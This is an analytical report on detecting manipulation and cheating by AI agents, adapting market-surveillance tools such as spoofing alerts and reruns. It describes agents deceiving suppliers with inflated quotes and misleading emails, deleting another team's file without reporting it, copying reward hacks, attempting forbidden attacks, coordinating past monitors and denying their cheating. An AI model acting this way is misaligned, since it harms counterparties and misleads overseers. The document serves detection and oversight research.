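In the first spoofing example, the best bid rose from $10.00 to $10.06 and fell back, so anyone could calculate the loss. Most of what agents do has no public price. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The damage depends on how much work the other team lost, which the agent's log would not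 record.

Accounts on an exchange are easier to compare than companies buying furniture. Thousands of accounts may trade the same share on the same day, while two furniture buyers differ in size, urgency and taste. AI agents offer a new kind of comparison, because many copies of one model may do the same job. But copies also share faults, so if 9,000 of 10,000 purchasing agents mislead suppliers, the honest 1,000 will look unusual.

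Regulators have a catalogue of market manipulation, but no comparable catalogue exists for agents. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a public collection by Reward Hacking in the Wild, holds 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. A language model sorted the reports into 14 overlapping categories and labeled 43% of them "other misalignment". Nobody has verified the reports, but a detector limited to the named categories could miss a lot of misbehavior.

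Operators can restore some of these conditions by giving an agent narrower tools. A purchasing system that lets an agent only request, accept and withdraw quotes has almost as few action types as an exchange.

### A spoof made of purchase quotes

Suppose a company tells its agent to buy 500 desks as cheaply as possible. Suppliers A and B both charge $200 a desk, but A charges $170 on orders of at least 2,000 desks.

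| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent asks A to quote for 2,000 desks, and A offers them at $170 each |
| 9:20 | The agent sends B the $170 price without mentioning the quantity |
| 10:05 | B cuts its price to $168 |
| 10:10 | The agent buys 500 desks from B |
| 10:12 | The agent withdraws its request to A |

The company pays $16,000 less than the list price. B's loss from the deception is harder to calculate. If honest bargaining would have brought B's price down to $190, the misleading quote cost B $11,000. A also wasted time on the quote, and may have turned away other customers to keep 2,000 desks available.

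Buyers often tell one supplier about another's offer. The deception here is asking for 2,000 desks that the buyer does not intend to buy, much as a spoofer enters bids it does not want filled. The earlier spoofing alert therefore needs only moderate changes, and the thresholds are again invented.

| Spoofing alert | Purchasing alert | Condition | The desk purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size relative to normal depth | Quantity requested relative to quantity needed | At least 3 times | 4 times |
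| Distance from the best price | Whether a rival supplier learned the quoted price | Yes | Yes |
| Share of the order filled | Share of the requested quantity bought | Under 5% | 0% |
| Time to cancellation | Time from quote to withdrawal | Under 2 days | 72 minutes |
| Trade on the other side | Purchase from the rival before the withdrawal | Less than 1 hour before | 2 minutes before |

The second row changes the most. A false bid must be near the best price for other traders to react to it, while a quote influences B only if B hears about it.

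To apply the alert, a detector needs the company's instruction, A's record of the request and withdrawal, the message to B, and B's record of the sale. It also needs an identifier showing that A and B dealt with the same buyer. As in the earlier chair example, the suppliers cannot see all of this, and the company has little reason to look. The detector should also check later purchases, because a buyer who returns to A for 2,000 desks the following week has probably not deceived anyone.

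Suppose a detector examines 100,000 purchases, catches 80% of the manipulative ones and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones.

| Base rate | Manipulative purchases | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 800 | 990 | 45% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

A 1% error rate may be optimistic. At the approximate error rates of Luo and colleagues' trained detector, the first row would have about 900 true alerts and 9,500 false ones.

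The base rate can also change faster among agents than among people. One update to a popular model could cause thousands of purchasing agents to start using the same trick overnight. If that raised the base rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, total alerts would rise from 1,008 to 1,790, while random variation would typically change the total by only about 30. A model provider that counted alerts for each version of its model would notice the jump, even though more than half the alerts would still be false.

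This alert would flag an honest buyer such as a contractor that fits out offices. Suppose the contractor has a firm order for 500 desks and is waiting to hear whether its client wants 1,500 more. The contractor's agent asks A for a quote on 2,000 and mentions the price to B. The client then decides against the extra desks, so the agent buys 500 from B and withdraws the request to A. This meets all five conditions. An analyst could clear the contractor by reading its emails with the client, or by checking whether it sometimes buys the larger quantity.

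### Persuasion that leaves no such pattern

Now suppose the agent never contacts A. Instead it sends B four emails over three weeks:

- The company is reviewing its furniture suppliers. (It does so every year.)
- Two manufacturers have recently cut their prices. (Neither sells the kind of desk the company wants.)
- How would B cope if it lost a large customer?
- B should send its best price by Friday.

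B concludes that it is about to lose the company's account and cuts its price by 10%, although the company never considered leaving. Every statement the agent made was true, and it neither inflated a quantity nor withdrew a request, so the purchasing alert has nothing to measure.

A broader definition of deception would not cover this either. Li and colleagues' rubric for identifying schemes counts a claim as deception only if it both conflicts with the records or the speaker's own position and has someone exposed or responding to it. B responded, but none of the four emails contains a claim that conflicts with the records.

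An investigator could instead test the overall impression the emails give by asking ten people with no background to read them and estimate the chance that the company will leave. If their estimates average 70% and the company's internal plans show no intention of leaving, the emails are misleading. But an honest, tough negotiator might produce a similar result. The investigator would have to decide how false an impression a buyer is allowed to create, and professional negotiators disagree about that.

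### Which methods carry over

| Method | Verdict | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Carry over with changes for structured deals; fail for persuasion | Free text has no fixed pattern |
| Peer comparison | Carries over with changes | Copies share faults and influence each other |
| Profit tracing | Carries over with changes | Many gains are not money |
| Episode linking | Carries over | Several companies hold the records |
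| Deviation tests for collusion | Carry over | They need an exact copy of each agent |
| Action limits | Carry over with changes for narrow tools; fail for general ones | One general tool can replace many blocked ones |

Pattern rules suit bookings, refunds, bids and other actions with a standard format. But a detector must also identify the agent responsible. In one of Luo and colleagues' tests, account B bought 29 shares while account A repeatedly bought and sold 300 at a time. Two of the four language models wrongly flagged B's purchase.

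Peer comparison can fail because agents copy one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) built 12 networks of 256 coding agents. Each agent could read the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One of the code tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code merely to pass that test, but in each network Vaid planted one agent that did so every round.

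The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A detector that compared each agent with its neighbours would be least likely to flag cheating where it was most common. It would be better to compare each agent with copies of itself that had not seen anyone else's work.

Tracing profits across venues works if the agent's gain is money, as in the desk purchase. An agent may instead gain a completed task or a better rating. The agent that deleted another team's file made no profit but freed up the space. An investigator would have to identify what the operator rewards, then look for cases where the agent improved its results by making someone else worse off.

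Linking actions into episodes matters even more for general agents than for traders, since a single scheme may involve emails, a web form and a payment. Li and colleagues' rubric is easy to adapt. For the desks, an episode would need to include an inflated request, a rival who learned the price, a purchase from that rival and the withdrawal of the request, so a withdrawn request alone would not be enough.

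Reviewers can apply at least the first stage of such a rubric fairly consistently. Two researchers separately marked which of 576 rounds contained relevant records, and they agreed on 563. They were only deciding which rounds to examine, so this does not show that reviewers would agree on whether manipulation took place. Both researchers also had to go through every round of a small experiment, so software would have to do most of the searching in a real business.

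Suppose several suppliers use AI agents to set prices, and their prices are all suspiciously high. A regulator could run copies of the agents, make one charge less and see whether the others punish it, as with the trading programs described earlier. Language-model agents complicate this test because they can also send messages, and Li and colleagues cite evidence that agents can coordinate without being detected by monitors that read what they write. The regulator should therefore run the test with and without a message channel.

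Limits on actions could prevent the desk scheme. If the purchasing system capped open requests at 1.5 times the quantity needed, it would reject any request for more than 750 desks, but it would also reject the contractor's honest request for 2,000.

Such limits are easier to evade when an agent has general-purpose tools. Stein gives the example of ChatGPT, which can open a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser with the user's password, or by running code with the right access key. Removing the dedicated tool may therefore not block access to the files. Caps on quantities or payments also wouldn't stop an agent from sending a true but misleading email.

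### Running the same agent again

If the operator has saved an AI agent's full state, an investigator can rerun the agent from that point with one fact changed and see what it does, which is impossible with a human trader. The earlier test of why an agent cancelled its bids works this way.

In the desk example, the investigator could restore the agent to its state just before it contacted A, then run it 100 times with B on its list of suppliers and 100 times without. Suppose the agent asks for 2,000 desks in 83 of the runs with B but only 6 of the runs without. With this many runs, chance could plausibly explain a gap of up to about 14 percentage points, but not one of 77. The inflated request evidently depends on having a rival supplier to influence.

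Removing B might change the agent's reasoning in other ways, so a second test should leave B on the list and add a note that B's prices are fixed. If the inflated requests disappear again, the agent is very likely making them to bargain with B.

Replaying a whole negotiation is harder than replaying one decision. If the agent asks supplier A for 500 desks in the replay instead of 2,000, A's recorded answer no longer applies, so the investigator has to simulate a new one. The result then depends partly on how realistic the simulated supplier is. Testing only the agent's next action avoids this problem but may miss a scheme that develops over several steps.

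A single rerun is also weak evidence. Li and colleagues ran each version of their market twice, changing nothing between runs, and ranked the agents by how much their scores had changed. Different agents came out ahead in each run, and the correlation between the two rankings was between −0.03 and 0.21, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship.

Vaid's other experiments, most of which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, show how much can be learned by changing one input. When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

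Vaid then showed agents the same cheat each time and changed only the text around it. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. This fell to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. The agents often cited the acceptance as a justification in their written reasoning, but such reasoning can leave out the real cause, so the experiment is better evidence of why they copied the cheat.

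In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 copied it, although nearly all of those cheats were labelled "rejected". On Canadian exchanges, by contrast, Brogaard and colleagues found that suspicious orders fell after the SEC publicised a manipulation case. The publicity may have made traders fear prosecution, whereas the agents had learned a method that worked from the record.

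An operator that catches a cheating agent should therefore consider hiding the cheat from other agents, although Vaid did not test whether this stops the spread. An early warning from an honest agent in the team chat cut the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84 when the record did not label the cheat. When the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

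Restarting an agent may help too. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on their next problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the gap narrowed, with rates of 39% and 32%.

All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid had planted the first cheat. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another 2026 study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model that behaves well in one setting may not in another.

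### How far tests predict real behaviour

Before anyone gives an agent real work, tests can measure how often it cheats. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, publishes cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

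| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be due to chance. Small differences are weaker evidence, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

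An average can also hide frequent cheating in one scenario. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24, but an operator whose work resembled that one scenario should expect a rate closer to 20%. Gray Swan also publishes results for each test environment, which are a better guide than the average for a particular job.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that a model's minor cheating is a warning about its behavior in more serious settings. Some support comes from Anthropic research, cited by Faisal, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. But a low cheating score is much weaker evidence that a model is safe elsewhere.

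*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), modelled on real incidents. GPT-6 Astra attempted forbidden attacks, including attacks through other organisations' software, more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Seven weeks later, Gray Swan reported that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate of any model. The newer version may have improved, or the two tests may measure different tendencies. AISI had also switched off the filters designed to block such attacks, so its results don't show whether a customer's copy could have carried them out.

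AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models cheated in every capability evaluation the institute examined. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to break the rules, with a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Asking an agent whether it cheated is unreliable. CyberScoop reports that models failed to acknowledge their cheating and less than half called it wrong when a user challenged them.

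Measured rates of cheating may also be too low because testers missed some of it. NIST used an automated tool to search old transcripts for cheating and counted only the cases that people confirmed. It warns that its figures reflect only what the tool detected and don't measure how often the models cheated.

An agent can also have a low rate because it is inactive. In ReguSim, GPT-6 Astra had a lower order rejection rate than Claude Fable, 8.9% against 11.5%. But it placed no orders in about 42% of sessions, compared with 11% for Claude Fable, and Luo and colleagues counted each of those sessions as having no rejections.

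Little systematic evidence comes from real use. *Reward Hacking in the Wild* includes 3,607 reports, of which 217 describe reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. Nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident, so these figures don't show how often reward hacking occurs. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. None of these agents effectively disabled its monitors or erased its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is encouraging, but an agent that did erase its logs would be less likely to appear on the list.

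Operators can check a test's prediction by reading a random sample of real logs. If 300 logs contain no cheating, the true rate is probably below 1%. This check works only for misconduct the reader can recognise, so it would probably miss the four emails to supplier B.

### Agents in simulated marketplaces

Experiments in which agents trade or bargain resemble the desk purchase more closely than coding and cybersecurity tests do. Several have produced manipulation or signs of it, including Byrd's posting trader, Margolin's silver traders and the MOON scheme. Li and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Erlei and Meub, in which expert agents could sustain fraud against others who had less information.

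These experiments show that manipulation between agents is possible, but not how common it would be in ordinary business, partly because some researchers supplied the scheme or the pressure. A more informative experiment would give purchasing agents an ordinary instruction to save money, let them deal with many suppliers, and count how often the agents asked for quantities they did not need.

Li and colleagues' market also shows why such an experiment should measure more than alerts. In two runs with falling prices, the gate flagged or blocked 49% and 59% of requests early on, but only 19% and 23% near the end. This drop does not necessarily mean the agents had become more honest. By then, 72% and 61% of their requests were to collect fees, partly because the rules required every agent to take a financial action each round and offered fee collection as a fallback.

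### The case against the comparison

A sceptic could argue that markets are the wrong model because everyone on an exchange accepts that a displayed order should be genuine. Bargaining has no such rule, and both sides expect buyers to exaggerate their alternatives and sellers to exaggerate demand. On this view, better logs would not help much, because there is no agreed offence to look for.

This argument is convincing for the four emails to supplier B but weaker for the desk quotes, because A acted on a request for 2,000 desks that was never genuine. Suppliers could also create the missing rule themselves, for example by requiring buyers to state whether a quantity is firm. A detector could then look for buyers that repeatedly fail to order quantities they said were firm.

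The sceptic could add that market surveillance works largely through fear of punishment. Detectors miss many schemes and cases take years, but a trader who might go to prison has a reason not to manipulate the market. Vaid's agents mostly copied a cheat even when the record they read mentioned a penalty, though that penalty had fallen on another agent. A fine on the operator could work differently, because the operator can retrain the agent, restrict its tools or switch it off.

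Perhaps the best objection is that AI developers can change the agent itself, which exchanges could never do with their traders. On Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. If a new version can remove most of the cheating, the money for elaborate detectors might be better spent on training and testing.

But developers cannot test every situation in which customers will use a model. GPT-5.6 Luna rarely cheated when working alone but did so almost every time it saw a teammate succeed by cheating. A developer that tested it only on its own would have had no reason to retrain it until someone noticed it cheating in a team. Once agents are deployed, noticing this requires a detector.
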